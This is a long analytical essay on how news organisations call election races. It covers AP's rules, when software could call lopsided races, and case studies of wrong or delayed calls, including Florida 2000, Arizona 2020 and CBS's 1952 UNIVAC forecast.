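In 2024, AP called some contested races as soon as polls closed, including West Virginia, Indiana and Kentucky for Donald Trump and Vermont for Kamala Harris. *How the AP is able to declare winners* (Yoon, 2024) explains that AP makes such a call only if one party has a record of lopsided wins in the area, and does not make it if AP's voter survey departs from the state's long-standing trends. AP also considers pre-election polls and, in states such as Florida and Texas that span two time zones, votes already counted in the earlier zone.

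The survey condition applies even where one party dominates. Democrats win the District of Columbia overwhelmingly, but AP ruled out calling any contest there at poll closing in 2024 because AP VoteCast didn't cover the district. AP's elections chief told Meir that AP never declares a winner without data from voters. Software should likewise treat missing data as a failed test.

When the Associated Press still used exit polls, it said it called major races at poll closing only if the leader's margin was large enough to overcome any potential error in the poll. Suppose a survey with a five-point margin of error gives a Republican a 12-point lead in a state the party usually wins by 30. The race passes this older test because 12 is more than five, but it fails the newer one because an 18-point drop is a large departure from history. The newer test is better for software because a result that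 surprising may reflect a faulty survey as well as a change in how the state votes.

Neither test helps much below the statewide level. AP's 2026 survey reached about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That averages 1,600 voters a state, enough to measure the margin in an even race to within about five points if the sample were perfectly random. The average for each of the 435 House districts is 184 voters, and the margin could be off by 14 points. A state legislative district would have far fewer respondents.

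Few contested races have adequate survey data at poll closing, and most of those are for president, Senate and governor. AP's editors sign off on all of them anyway, so automating these calls would save almost no time. Automation would save time on the thousands of legislative races, but those have no usable survey, so the software has to wait for votes.

### Sampling the first returns

Software may not have to wait long for votes before it can call a race. In Nieman Reports' *How the AP Calls Elections*, Sally Buzbee, who oversaw AP's race calls until 2021, said that AP and the television networks have a program that randomly samples the first reports from a state such as Alabama. If no county or precinct is out of line with expectations, the desk calls the race on "a very thin slice of actual vote count". A decision editor still looks at the data before approving the call, even when the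 margin is large.

Early returns aren't a random sample of the state, so the method compares each place with its own past results. Suppose a Republican usually wins a state by 65% to 35%. For the Democrat to win, voters must shift by an average of more than 15 points. Counties with a tenth of the state's voters then report, and none has moved towards the Democrat by more than four points. For the Democrat to win now, the other counties would have to move by more than 16 points on average. Such a large difference within one state is very unlikely, unless the early counties share something that the others lack.

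A program therefore has to check which places have reported as well as what they reported. Akashic makes a similar check before it publishes a probability of winning, which it keeps separate from its calls. It requires a minimum number of votes from a sufficiently varied set of places, and it withholds the probability if the votes counted so far come disproportionately from one method of voting. If a condition stops being met, it removes the published probability. Automated calls need at least as much protection, since a call is harder to retract than a probability.

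For a legislative race, the lopsided test might require that the party won the last three comparable elections by at least 20 points. Returns would have to come from several precincts and from both mail and in-person ballots, and the party's share in each group would have to be within five points of its past share. The count would also have to pass its checks and match a second source. These numbers are only a starting point, and a desk should set its own by replaying past elections.

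The requirement for a verified count matters even when the lead is huge, because the lead itself may come from a reporting error. AP made two wrong calls in more than 2,500 contested primaries in 2024, both in state legislative races. One of them came from incorrect results reported by election officials, which AP says has historically been the main reason for its errors (WBUR).

### What should send a race to a person

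A desk can identify some exclusions weeks before the election and enter them in a list that the software can't change. Others appear only during the count.

| Condition | Why a large lead isn't enough | When the desk knows |
|---|---|---|
| New district lines | Past results come from a different set of voters | Before the election |
| Weak history | A new office or a strong independent leaves no reliable baseline | Before |
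| Primary | The candidates share a party, so past party votes don't separate them | Before |
| Ranked-choice counting | Later preferences can overturn a first-round lead | Before |
| Runoff threshold | The leader may fall short of the share needed to win outright | Before |
| Control of a chamber | A single call may announce who will govern | Before or during |
| Unknown mail ballots | Their number and their split are both uncertain | During the count |
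| Sources disagree | The lead itself may be wrong | During |
| Results far from expectation | Either the data are wrong or the past is a poor guide | During |
| Possible recount | Small corrections could change the winner | During |

Redistricting affects more races than it used to, because states no longer wait for the census to change their maps. Texas and California both redrew their congressional maps in 2025. A desk can rebuild past results for a new district by adding up its precincts, but some counties report mail ballots only as a countywide total, so the desk has to guess how to divide them. Akashic gave a related reason for reporting no House races live in 2026. When a district crosses county lines, county totals can't be combined into a district result without guessing.

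Software should not call primaries, because its main tool, the shift from a past result, has no baseline there. People can evidently call them well. AP made two errors in 2,500 contested primaries, a rate of 0.08%, which is about the same as its overall rate. Decision Desk HQ lists nine calls for national offices that it or AP has retracted since 2016, and six were in primaries. In one of them, Missouri's 1st congressional district in 2020, mail ballots moved the lead to Cori Bush after Decision Desk HQ had projected a different winner. The list can't give an error rate, because it doesn't show how many primaries the two organisations called, and it was compiled by Decision Desk HQ, which competes with AP.

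A program that checks only the leader's margin can't determine whether a race will go to a runoff. Suppose a state requires a majority to win. With 700,000 of a million votes counted, the leader has 52%, or 364,000, and the nearest of several rivals has 25%, or 175,000. Even if every remaining vote went to one of those two, the rival would need 81.5% of them to catch up, so first place is settled for practical purposes. But the leader needs more than 136,000 of the last 300,000 votes, or about 45.3%, to avoid a runoff. If the program declared the leader the winner at this point, the call could be wrong even if the leader finished first.

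In a ranked-choice race, the leader in first preferences can still lose. If three candidates have 42%, 38% and 20% of first preferences, the second-place candidate wins with the support of just over 60% of the third candidate's voters, assuming they all rank somebody else. A program could safely call the race if the leader's count exceeded half of all first preferences, including those still to be counted. But few general elections in the United States use ranked-choice voting, so a special rule for them would save people very little work.

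Control of a chamber is the only exclusion in the table that depends on other races. If a party has won 48 of the 51 seats it needs and ten remain uncalled, any of the ten could decide control. The software should then stop calling seats in that chamber, which has little downside if it has already called the lopsided ones. According to WBUR, AP editors also review such races closely to see whether they can make an exception to AP's usual margin rules. That requires judging news value as well as votes, which software has no good way to do.

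### AP's margin rules

AP once refused to call any race close enough to require a recount, but its published rules for narrow leads have changed several times since. The Christian Science Monitor's *How the Associated Press determines election results* (2020) gives the fullest later version. MPR News' *FAQ*, an AP text from January 2024, has fewer numbers and a looser rule on recounts. The text WBUR published that October matches the MPR version.

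| | 2020 version | 2024 versions |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | AP may not call a race under 0.5 points | The same |
| US House, on election night | Generally no call under 1,000 votes | No separate rule |
| State legislatures, on election night | No call under 2 points or 100 votes | AP may not call under 2 points or 100 votes |
| Recounts | No call in a mandatory recount range, or where the final margin could enter it | AP may call if the lead in raw votes is too large for a recount to change |

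The missing House rule matters only in races with fewer than 200,000 votes. In larger races, half a point is more than 1,000 votes, so the general rule was already stricter. Similarly, the 100-vote rule for legislatures matters only when fewer than 5,000 people vote, since two points is more than 100 votes in any larger race. In a district with 20,000 voters, two points is 400 votes.

The change on recounts is more important. AP bases it on the record of more than 30 statewide recounts since 2000. Only three changed the outcome, and each of those races was decided by hundreds of votes. AP's 2020 call in Wisconsin would have met the older rule too, because Joe Biden led by about 0.6 points and Wisconsin holds recounts only on request. The newer policy makes a difference where a recount is automatic and the lead is a small percentage of the vote but many thousands of votes.

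According to OPB's *The AP has called winners in elections for more than 170 years* (2024), AP may decline to call a race with a margin under half a point unless the margin is too wide for a recount to change. The corresponding passage in AP's 2025 explainer, by Sweedler, describes "too close to call" without mentioning half a point. It is unclear whether AP still used the figure in 2026.

Most of these rules allow AP's editors to wait but don't require it. Software can't exercise that discretion, so a desk would have to choose a fixed version of the rules. The 2020 rules are the safest choice because they cover the final margin as well as the current one. If they exclude a race, a person can still call it a minute later under the looser policy.

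A rule based only on recount laws would miss close races in states that don't provide for recounts. On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, the Democrat Scott Colom led the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith in Mississippi by 1,724 votes, about a tenth of a point, with roughly 95% counted (Skinner, *Scott Colom vs. Cindy Hyde-Smith*, 2026). Mississippi law provides for neither automatic nor requested recounts (ABC News, *What to know about recounts in Mississippi*, 2026). A program that checked only whether the margin was inside the state's recount range would have found no range and allowed software to call the race, which the half-point rule would have prevented.

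### Three invented races

Three races show how the procedure works. One has two candidates for two seats in a state legislature. The other two are ordinary two-candidate races with 100,000 voters each.

| | Two candidates for two seats | 40-point lead | 3-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes counted | None | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Leader and trailing candidate | – | 21,000 and 9,000 | 41,200 and 38,800 |
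| Outstanding vote | – | 70,000 | 20,000 |
| Needed share | – | 58.6% | 56.0% |
| Trailing candidate's share so far | – | 30.0% | 48.5% |
| Forecast share of outstanding vote | – | 33.0% | 54.8% |
| Result of the procedure | Automated call at the last poll closing | Automated call | A person decides |

The software can call the legislative race without any counted votes. It confirms that both names are on the official list, that nobody has registered as a write-in, and that neither candidate has died or withdrawn. Because the state has two time zones, the software publishes the call when the western polls close.

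The formula used for the governor's race gives needed shares less than three points apart for the other two races, so a program that ranked races by needed share would treat them as almost equally safe. The races differ much more in how far the trailing candidate must improve on their share so far. In the race with the 40-point lead, the trailing candidate has 30% of the votes already counted and needs 58.6% of the rest, a jump of 28.6 points. The trailing candidate in the other race has to improve by only 7.5 points.

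Even that comparison assumes the remaining ballots resemble the ones already counted, and past results can show whether they are likely to. In the race with the 40-point lead, suppose the trailing party won 31% last time in the places that have reported and 34% in those that haven't. It is running one point behind its past share, so the forecast for the outstanding vote is 33%, more than 25 points short of what the party needs. If such forecasts had a standard error of eight points, which would be very poor, the chance of a comeback would still be only about one in 1,500, assuming the errors follow a bell curve. With a standard error of five points, it would be far smaller. The call also holds if the turnout estimate is wrong, because a party that wins 33% of each new batch falls further behind however many batches remain.

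In the race with the 3-point lead, suppose 12,000 of the outstanding ballots are mail votes from a city where the trailing party usually wins 58%, and the other 8,000 come from precincts that usually split evenly. The forecast is

(12,000 × 0.58 + 8,000 × 0.50) / 20,000 = 54.8%

The apparent gap of 7.5 points has shrunk to 1.2. With a standard error of three points, the trailing candidate has about one chance in three of winning. The leader's advantage also depends heavily on turnout. If 25,000 ballots remained instead of 20,000, the trailing candidate would tie by winning 54.8% of them. Even if every estimate were exactly right, the leader would win by 480 votes, or 0.48 points, which is within the half-point margin in AP's rule.

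Different voting histories would reverse both judgements without changing the share of the remaining votes that each trailing candidate needs. If the 20,000 ballots came from places where the trailing party usually wins 45%, the 3-point lead would be safe, and the chance of a comeback would be about one in 8,000. If the 30,000 votes behind the 40-point lead all came from the leader's strongholds, and the trailing party usually won 60% everywhere else, the trailing candidate would be the favourite. Winning 60% of the remaining 70,000 votes would add 42,000, bringing that candidate's total to 51,000, enough to win the race.

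The procedure would send even the safe version of the 3-point race to a person, because its history doesn't qualify it as lopsided. This is a small drawback, since an analyst who can see where the ballots come from could call the race quickly.

### Whether upsets defeat the procedure

An upset is a race that people thought was safe, so critics can fairly object that if software calls the races that look safe, it will be wrong in the ones that matter most. Skinner reports that in the 2026 midterms, Democrats won Senate seats in Texas and South Carolina, and the race was nearly tied in Mississippi, which Trump had carried by more than 20 points two years earlier and which had last elected a Democratic senator in 1982. Software that relied on past results would have classed Mississippi as lopsided.

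Past results only make a race eligible. Current data must also fit those results before the software calls it, and an upset in a lopsided race would produce a very large mismatch. A candidate has to gain ten points of the vote to draw level in a state that the other party won by 20. In Mississippi, the counted areas must have moved towards Colom by more than ten points on average compared with the 2024 presidential vote. A check that excluded any race with a five-point shift would almost certainly have excluded this one, unless the first places to report had hardly moved. A desk should worry more about races whose usual margins are barely large enough to qualify, where a smaller, less visible shift is enough for an upset.

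As a rough estimate, suppose software considers 3,000 lopsided races in a night and one in 500, or six, is an upset. If the check removes 95% of the upsets, the software makes an average of 0.3 wrong calls a night, or about one in 10,000. If it also removes 5% of the normal races, people have to look at about 150 extra ones. At two minutes each, that is five hours of work, or one hour for a team of five. The extra work seems worthwhile, which is a reason to make the check sensitive even though nearly all its alarms would be false.

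Upsets tend to come on the same night and in the same direction, so an average of 0.3 wrong calls a night could mean nine clean elections and then one with three errors. A desk can reduce this risk by letting surprises in one race affect calls in others. If several supposedly safe Republican seats in a state fail the check, the software should stop calling Republican seats there until people have worked out why. It could also apply a stricter limit in neighbouring states.

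The reply is weakest for calls at poll closing, where the only current evidence may be a survey. A survey that understated one party, as the 2026 polling averages did, could agree with history and still be wrong, and there would be no votes yet to contradict either. That is another reason to leave contested races at poll closing to people and to let software call lopsided races only from counted votes. Even then, the software could miss an upset that came entirely from late mail ballots or from a city that hadn't reported, because the early returns would look normal. The best protection is to require votes from different kinds of places and from more than one method of voting, but the software will then sometimes have to wait hours to call a race that everyone watching considers finished.

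## Close races: what people decide and how they get it wrong

When software leaves a close race to people, they start with the same vote totals and arithmetic. They can improve on the software only if they have information it lacks or notice that one of its assumptions has failed.

### How a desk handles a close race

A desk first has to find out which ballots remain. AP assigns race callers to each state, and on election night they stay in constant contact with the team counting the vote, Stephen Ohlemacher, who directs them, told the Associated Press in 2020. The callers already know how many people in each county usually vote by mail and whether the county can count those ballots that night. In some states they have to ask for almost all other information. PBS News reported that AP's journalists and analysts contacted Mississippi's 82 counties directly after the 2026 midterms, because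 the state has no central system for reporting votes and few of its counties post results online.

The race callers then compare the remaining ballots by place and type. Sally Buzbee, AP's former executive editor, told Nieman Reports how this worked in Wisconsin in 2016. At about 1:30 or 2 a.m., a batch of Milwaukee votes arrived. Hillary Clinton won it, as AP expected, but not by enough to threaten Donald Trump's lead. Milwaukee was one of her best chances to catch up, so AP declared that Trump had won Wisconsin and therefore the presidency.

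Next, the desk looks for reasons its estimate could be wrong. ABC described its methods in 2000 to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, and its list of checks is still a good one. Analysts considered the likely absentee vote, the places that had not reported, any gap between the exit poll and the count in the same precincts, and warnings of irregularities.

Finally, more than one person has to agree to a call. Buzbee described a race caller proposing a call and an editor replying that they should wait for another 20% of the vote because one county had been slow. For very close and consequential races, Buzbee had to understand the data and approve the call. In 2000, ABC required both members of a two-person team to agree. Such rules help most when the people have different information, because two analysts reading the same faulty data may make the same mistake.

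Arizona's 2018 Senate race shows what local knowledge adds. When counting stopped for the night, the Republican, Martha McSally, led by over 13,000 votes, according to the Associated Press. AP made no call because its analysts knew that many ballots remained, mostly in areas where the Democrat, Kyrsten Sinema, was winning. AP declared Sinema the winner six days later, after another 700,000 votes had been counted. Her final margin was just under 56,000 votes.

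Sinema needed only 50.9% of those 700,000 ballots to catch up, and the final margin suggests she won about 55%. Software with an accurate figure for the outstanding vote would also have left the race uncalled. AP's analysts could supply that figure, and they knew the late ballots would probably favour the trailing candidate.

### Too early and too close

AP uses two labels for uncalled races, depending on the kind of doubt. More counting will probably settle a race that is "too early to call," while one that is "too close to call" may have to wait for provisional ballots or a recount. CBS News' *Election Night* says that after the 2000 election, a review at CBS recommended telling viewers which kind of doubt applied.

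On 10 November 2026, a week after the midterms, AP still described more than a dozen races as too early to call. In Mississippi's Senate race, the Democrat, Scott Colom, led by about 2,600 votes. Officials had processed about 14,200 provisional ballots and accepted roughly 80%, and up to 2,700 mail ballots could still arrive by that day's deadline. If none of these were in the totals, they would add about 14,000 votes, and the Republican, Cindy Hyde-Smith, would need 59% of them to catch up. A Republican could plausibly win that share in Mississippi, and it was unclear how many other ballots remained.

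Both the remaining ballots and the counting rules made the outcome of Alaska's Senate race uncertain. Mary Peltola, a Democrat, led by about 2,500 votes with an estimated 76% counted, but was just over a percentage point short of a majority. If no candidate reached a majority, officials would count voters' later preferences on 18 November, which was also the last day for absentee ballots from abroad to arrive.

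There was a different reason the race for governor of Alaska had not been called. The Democrat, Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins, led Bernadette Wilson by about 45,000 votes, 49.6% to 28.9%, also with about 76% counted. He needed about 51.3% of the remaining ballots to win outright. If those ballots split like the earlier ones, Wilson could win on later preferences only by gaining at least 96% of the votes cast for other candidates. It was therefore much clearer who would win than whether the race would need another round of counting. A person could have made a good case for calling it, although a desk with a strict rule for ranked-choice races would wait.

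The race in Minnesota's 1st congressional district was nearer to being too close to call. About 300 votes separated the candidates, with an estimated 99% of the vote counted. If 300,000 people had voted (a guess for illustration), about 3,000 ballots remained, and the trailing candidate needed 55% of them to catch up. AP could reasonably have changed its label to "too close to call" once only provisional and late absentee ballots were left.

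Officials may still recount or check ballots after the count is nearly complete. In South Carolina's 2nd district, officials were conducting a recount although the Republican led by about 3,000 votes. Kansas had ordered a hand check of selected ballots in its race for governor, where the margin was under one point.

### Florida, 2000: the call for Gore

In 2000 the presidency depended on Florida, and the five networks called the state wrongly for Al Gore and then too soon for George W. Bush. They all relied on data and forecasts from the Voter News Service (VNS), which they owned jointly with AP, but each decided for itself when to call a race.

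Most of Florida's polls closed at 7 p.m. Eastern time, and those in the western panhandle closed an hour later. By about 7:50 p.m., according to Shepard's *How They Blew It* (2001), VNS had exit-poll data from most of its 45 survey precincts and actual votes from a few of its 120 sample precincts. Its model showed Gore 5.4 points ahead.

VNS required a "critical value" of 2.6 before a call. Gore's was 3.2, and the status on the screen was "Call". This value appears to be the lead divided by its standard error. If so, the standard error was about 1.7 points, and Bush would have had about one chance in 1,500 of winning, assuming the errors followed a bell curve. NBC called Florida for Gore at 7:49, and CBS, Fox, AP and CNN followed by 7:55.

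Three errors had made the lead look much safer than it was. The exit poll overstated Gore's support, by 16 points in Tampa alone according to Konner's *The Case for Caution*. VNS checked for this by comparing the exit poll with actual votes in the same precincts, but the first few precincts to report were unusual and made it look as if the poll had understated Gore's support.

The model also used the 1998 governor's race for comparison, but ABC later found that the 1996 presidential race was a better match. A desk can check for this problem by running the forecast against several past elections. The race isn't ready to call if the projected winner depends on which past election is used.

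The largest known modelling error may have been in the absentee vote. VNS expected absentee ballots to make up 7.5% of the total and to be 15.3 points more Republican than Election Day ballots. They made up 12% and were 23.7 points more Republican. Multiplying the two numbers in each pair gives the effect on the statewide result:

expected: 0.075 × 15.3 = 1.1 points

actual: 0.12 × 23.7 = 2.8 points

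The model was therefore off by 1.7 points if Konner's figures describe the Republican lead. If they describe the Republican share, it was off by about 3.4 points, because each point of share moves the lead by two. Florida ended in a virtual tie, so absentee ballots alone could explain between a third and two-thirds of the 5.4-point miss.

Shepard reported that some experts did not blame the exit polls. ABC's investigation and Konner's later article both found that the polls overstated Gore's support. Their explanation is more convincing because it identifies where the check on the polls failed.

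Christopher Achen and Kenneth Goldstein, political scientists whom ABC had stationed at VNS, advised against the call. Achen had spent four days studying why the service's model had picked the wrong winner of New Hampshire's 1996 Senate race, and had developed his own rule to avoid repeating the error. He thought Gore's chance of winning Florida was about 85%, while the model's estimate was above 99%. If the 5.4-point lead was right, an 85% chance would imply a standard error of about 5.2 points, three times the model's.

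Paul Freedman, an analyst at ABC's headquarters, also wanted to wait. But by 8 p.m. the other networks had made the call, and the head of ABC's desk decided to follow. Anchor Peter Jennings announced it at 8:02. ABC's two-person rule didn't prevent the call. Achen and Goldstein were the desk's liaisons with VNS, so the rule may not have given either of them a veto. Achen told Shepard that they could have argued harder.

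Goldstein kept watching Florida after the call, although analysts normally moved on once they had called a race. He noticed that new votes from Duval County helped the Republican candidate for Senate but gave Gore a surge in the presidential race. According to Shepard, a VNS operator had typed an extra digit at 9:07 p.m., giving Gore 43,023 votes instead of 4,302. AP's president, Louis Boccardi, told Congress that election officials had made the mistake. The error came more than an hour after the Gore call, so it could only have delayed the retraction.

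The head of CBS News said in CBS News' *Why Network Calls Were Wrong* that at about 9:20 p.m. his desk began to doubt both Duval's total and the Tampa exit poll. VNS had corrected the total by 9:38. CBS withdrew the call at 9:54, and the others had withdrawn theirs by shortly after 10:16.

### Florida, 2000: the call for Bush

At 2:05 a.m., VNS had Bush ahead by 29,386 votes. Five minutes later his lead was 51,433. Much of that jump came from a faulty memory card in Volusia County.

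A voting machine in the county's Precinct 216 had stopped working properly, so staff loaded its card at the election office at 10:02 p.m. An observer soon noticed that Gore's total had gone down. At 1:24 a.m., a precinct-by-precinct printout showed that Precinct 216 had recorded 2,813 votes for Bush and minus 16,022 for Gore. According to Meyer's *Glitch led to 'Bush wins' call*, the true figures were 22 and 193, so the card had moved the margin by 19,006 votes.

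VNS put the faulty total into its system at 2:08 a.m., 44 minutes after the county had found the error. Gore's total in the county fell by 10,467 votes. Joe Lenski, who was analysing the results for CBS and CNN, told Shepard that VNS required a manager to approve a drop that large, but the rule didn't stop the figure.

VNS had also underestimated the outstanding vote. It expected 179,713 more ballots, but more than 359,000 arrived, according to a CBS News report on the service's own review. The share Gore needed under different assumptions shows how the two errors reinforced each other.

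| Outstanding ballots | Bush's lead with the Volusia error, 51,433 | Bush's lead without it, about 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 179,713, the estimate | 64.3% | 58.3% |
| 359,000, the later count | 57.2% | 54.2% |

ABC's screens showed that Gore needed just over 63% of the remaining votes, slightly less than this two-candidate formula gives. With both errors corrected, he needed about 54%, and he must have won roughly that share because the final result was nearly tied. Correcting either error alone would still have left him with a difficult target, but Broward and Palm Beach, two large and heavily Democratic counties, had many votes left to count.

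Fox called Florida and the presidency for Bush at 2:16 a.m. CBS and NBC followed at 2:17, CNN at 2:18 and ABC at 2:20. Achen had again advised ABC to wait, because he couldn't tell whether the absentee votes were in and because he expected errors in the totals so late at night. By about 4 a.m. the networks were withdrawing the call.

Warren Mitofsky, who led the joint CBS and CNN desk, defended his reasoning to Meyer. "You can't make up 50,000 out of 180,000," he said, and he told Meyer he would have made the call even if he hadn't heard anyone else's. His calculation was reasonable, but both numbers in it were wrong. He later told Shepard that he would not have made the call if he had known that 360,000 ballots remained.

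The model's forecast was more accurate than its inputs, though this may have been luck. Meyer reported that it projected a 30,000-vote fall in Bush's lead, which would have meant a tie from the correct starting point. A fall that large required Bush to lose by 17 points over 180,000 ballots, but by only eight over the 359,000 that actually arrived. The model apparently underestimated the number of remaining ballots and overestimated Gore's share of them, and the two errors cancelled out.

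### Why AP waited

AP had joined the Gore call, so errors in VNS's forecasts could mislead its staff too. But AP also had its own vote count in Florida, and its local reporters phoned in new totals early and frequently. That count showed Bush's lead shrinking by nearly 26,000 votes, from 56,486 at 1:47 a.m. to 30,513 at 2:16, the minute Fox made its call.

Boccardi gave Congress somewhat different figures, with Bush leading by about 45,000 votes shortly after 2 a.m. and by under 16,000 about 15 minutes later. In both accounts, the lead was falling quickly when the networks thought it was safe.

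AP's editors in Washington asked Will Lester, who had worked on its Florida election coverage for 11 years, whether they could call the race. Lester said no, because enough ballots remained uncounted in Broward and Palm Beach to erase Bush's lead. Newspapers were close to their final deadlines, and dozens of editors phoned to ask why AP hadn't named a winner. At 3:11 a.m., AP told its customers that Bush led by only about 6,000 votes and that the result was still uncertain.

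AP's caution may partly have been a reaction to the mistake over Gore. Its executive editor, Jonathan Wolman, told Shepard that he had wondered about this at the time. But the editors also had specific reasons to wait, which they could check against the count every few minutes. The networks' staff were looking at the wrong totals and did not wait. Software with AP's totals and a sound estimate of the ballots left in each county could have reached the same decision as AP's editors.

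### Separating the errors

The reviews of Florida found problems in the models, the data and the decisions that people made. They call for different repairs.

| Error | Kind | Call affected | A check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong size and split of the absentee vote | Model | Gore | Absentee ballots returned and a separate survey of those voters |
| Unsuitable past election | Model | Gore | The same forecast using several past elections |
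| Exit poll overstated Gore | Data | Gore | More counted votes from varied precincts |
| Negative votes in Volusia | Data | Bush | A hold on falling totals, plus AP's count |
| Half the outstanding ballots missing | Model | Bush | Ballots cast minus ballots counted |
| Desk overruled its analysts' doubts | Human | Both | A right for any analyst to delay the call |
| Desks ignored other vote counts | Human | Bush | A compulsory second source |

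VNS hired the Research Triangle Institute to examine its methods. Paul Biemer, a statistician at the institute, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the screens left out important sources of error, so the true risk of a wrong call could be much higher than the risk shown. He also criticised the decision rules for not accounting for new data arriving constantly. Software that tests a race after every update has the same problem.

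CNN commissioned another review from the journalist James Risser, the commentator Ben Wattenberg and Joan Konner, a former dean of Columbia's journalism school. According to PBS (2001), they blamed hasty work and too much confidence in experts and polls, and said the networks had "staged a collective drag race". They recommended that networks stop using exit polls and sample precincts to call races, wait until all of a state's polls close, and check every available source.

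Using only counted votes would probably have prevented the Gore call, since VNS had just 237,115 counted votes at the time, but not the Bush call, which came after 97% of precincts had reported. The advice to check every source was much more useful for the Bush call, because AP's totals and Florida's official returns were both available.

A second source also has to be connected to the system it is meant to check. On election night, ABC believed that VNS was checking its count against AP's, and learned afterwards that it was not. CBS's desk relied entirely on VNS and missed news coming out of Florida, according to Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda*. Nobody should rely on a safeguard until they have seen it stop a false result in a rehearsal.

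It is harder to tell how much competition contributed. The networks made the Bush call within four minutes of each other, but desks reading the same wrong figures could have done that without copying anyone. ABC's calls are better evidence of pressure, because the network was last both times and had analysts who wanted to wait. Its president, David Westin, told Congress that a desk feels a lot of pressure when four competitors have already named the next president. The Los Angeles Times reported that CNN's political director, Tom Hannon, announced the Bush call a minute after someone shouted that MSNBC had made it.

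Shepard reported that ABC later banned televisions from its decision desk. That was sensible, but it removed only one source of pressure. The AP editors who waited knew what the networks had announced, and a better count helped them resist the pressure to follow.

### Arizona, 2020

Fox News called Arizona for Joe Biden on election night in 2020. Biden was 8.5 points ahead with an estimated 73% of the vote counted, according to New York Times figures in Axios' *How media decision desks declare history*. Trump needed about 61% of the remaining ballots to overtake him and won 59%. AP called the state a few hours after Fox, while ABC, CBS, CNN and NBC waited until nine days after Election Day.

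Fox had a reasoned case for its call. Poynter (2020) explained that its desk combined the votes already counted with an estimate of those remaining, and worked mainly independently of the newsroom. Mediaite's *I'm Sorry, We're Not Wrong* (2020) reported that Arnon Mishkin, who ran the desk, was asked on air that night whether he was 100% sure and answered "Absolutely." Late ballots cut Biden's lead, but Trump never caught up, and Fox never withdrew the call.

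Decision Desk HQ decided to wait before calling the same race. Its *Arizona 2020* (2021) explains that the firm had tracked when each party's voters returned their mail ballots. Republicans had returned more in the last two weeks before the election, and Arizona's counties counted ballots roughly in the order they received them. The firm therefore expected a strong shift to Trump and thought he could plausibly win the 60% to 62% of the outstanding vote that he needed. It called Arizona for Biden on 12 November.

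This account is a sales document written after the result was known, so its confident claims deserve some scepticism. But its central prediction fits what happened, and the reason given for it is specific enough to test against records of returned ballots that existed before the count.

The call was riskier than the gap between 61% and 59% suggests. According to Decision Desk HQ's figures, Biden led by nearly 200,000 votes on election night and won by about 11,000. If Trump won 59% of the later ballots, it would have taken about 1.05 million of them to shrink the lead that much, but the estimate that 73% of votes were in implies only about 870,000. With 1.05 million left, Trump needed about 59.5%, so he fell short by roughly half a point.

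These figures are rounded, but even when read generously, they make complete certainty hard to defend. Suppose a desk had forecast that Trump would win 50% of the remaining ballots, 11 points less than he seemed to need. To keep the risk below one in 200, its standard error could be no more than about 4.3 points. Trump then beat the forecast by nine points, which would happen about once in 57 elections if that standard error were right. The desk might have been unlucky, but it would have good reason to suspect that its standard error was too small.

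Fox named the right winner, but arguably too soon. Decision Desk HQ had found a reason for the late shift before it happened, and a desk that missed or discounted that reason was taking a larger risk than it realised. Fox's supporters are still right that a call should stand if later votes don't overturn it, and that a narrow final margin doesn't by itself prove the forecast was poor.

The call angered Trump's White House and surprised Fox's own anchors, according to CJME. On 16 November, after Biden won the presidency, Fox's chief executive met anchors Bret Baier and Martha MacCallum to discuss the fallout. The anchors argued that the network should consider viewers' reactions as well as statistics when it called races, according to *Fox News anchors argued viewers' feelings override statistics and numbers*, in which the liberal watchdog Media Matters summarizes a recording that the New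 York Times obtained.

In January 2021, two of the people most closely involved left Fox News: Bill Sammon, who had decided when the desk's projections were ready to air, and Chris Stirewalt, the politics editor, who had defended the Arizona call on television. ABC News (2024) carried a report that both were "essentially fired" after the outcry. The Washington Post reported in *Top Fox News managers depart amid Murdoch concerns over Arizona election night* (2021) that Rupert Murdoch, whose family controls Fox, was unhappy with how the network handled the call. One employee described Stirewalt's dismissal as an overreaction to Trump and the audience.

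A desk could reasonably have criticised the call for underestimating the late Republican vote. Considering viewers' feelings would not have improved that estimate, because their feelings did not affect which ballots remained. It would also teach analysts to treat equally strong evidence differently depending on who was winning.

### UNIVAC, 1952

CBS made the opposite mistake in 1952, when its election-night team didn't trust an accurate forecast. Early in the evening, with about 3.4 million votes counted, the UNIVAC computer predicted that Dwight Eisenhower would win 438 electoral votes and Adlai Stevenson 93. Pre-election polls had pointed to a close race, so the people running the broadcast found a landslide hard to believe.

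They held the forecast back, and UNIVAC's operators adjusted the program until it predicted a much closer race. As more votes arrived, the landslide became obvious, and a spokesman for the computer's maker admitted on air that the first forecast had been right. Eisenhower won by 442 electoral votes to 89.

The doubts were reasonable. The machine was new and used only a small part of the count, and it forecast about 63% of the two-party vote for Eisenhower, who won about 55%. Nobody could have known from one run that its electoral vote forecast would be so accurate.

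Changing the program was still the wrong response to that doubt. The operators had no new votes and had found no fault in the data or the method. They adjusted the forecast to fit what people already expected, which made it useless as a check on those expectations. They could have kept the original forecast and compared it with the votes as more came in.

### Whether people improve on software

In these cases, people did best when they had specific information that the software lacked. Achen knew how VNS's model had failed before, and Goldstein saw that Duval's results made no sense across two contests. AP's editors had a faster count and someone who knew Florida's late-reporting counties. People's decisions got worse when they deferred to rivals' announcements or to expectations set by the polls.

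Better software could now do some of this work, such as comparing contests in Duval, rejecting a negative vote total in Volusia and tracking which party's mail ballots had arrived late in Arizona. Close races may therefore not always need people for the arithmetic, but someone would still need to ask a county clerk about an unexpected change, or recognise a problem that the programmers hadn't anticipated.

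A handful of famous elections can't show how often people improve on software. Nobody has published a count of how often analysts delayed a sound call for no good reason or quietly stopped a bad one. A desk could measure this by recording the software's decision before its analysts discuss the race, and then recording any new fact that led them to disagree.

Because a wrong call does more harm than a delay, people can be useful even if their judgement is only moderately good. CBS delayed a correct forecast by a few hours because it distrusted UNIVAC, while ABC overruled its doubters and so contributed to a false call in a presidential election. If a wrong call is 200 times as harmful as a delay, as NBC's threshold implies, an analyst could needlessly delay 100 sound calls for every wrong one prevented and still do more good than harm.

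## Keeping people able to stop or overrule the software

A person on the decision desk protects against wrong calls only if they have time to look at a call and a way to stop it. If one person has to approve thousands of calls a night, their approval may add very little protection.

### Approval, veto and later review

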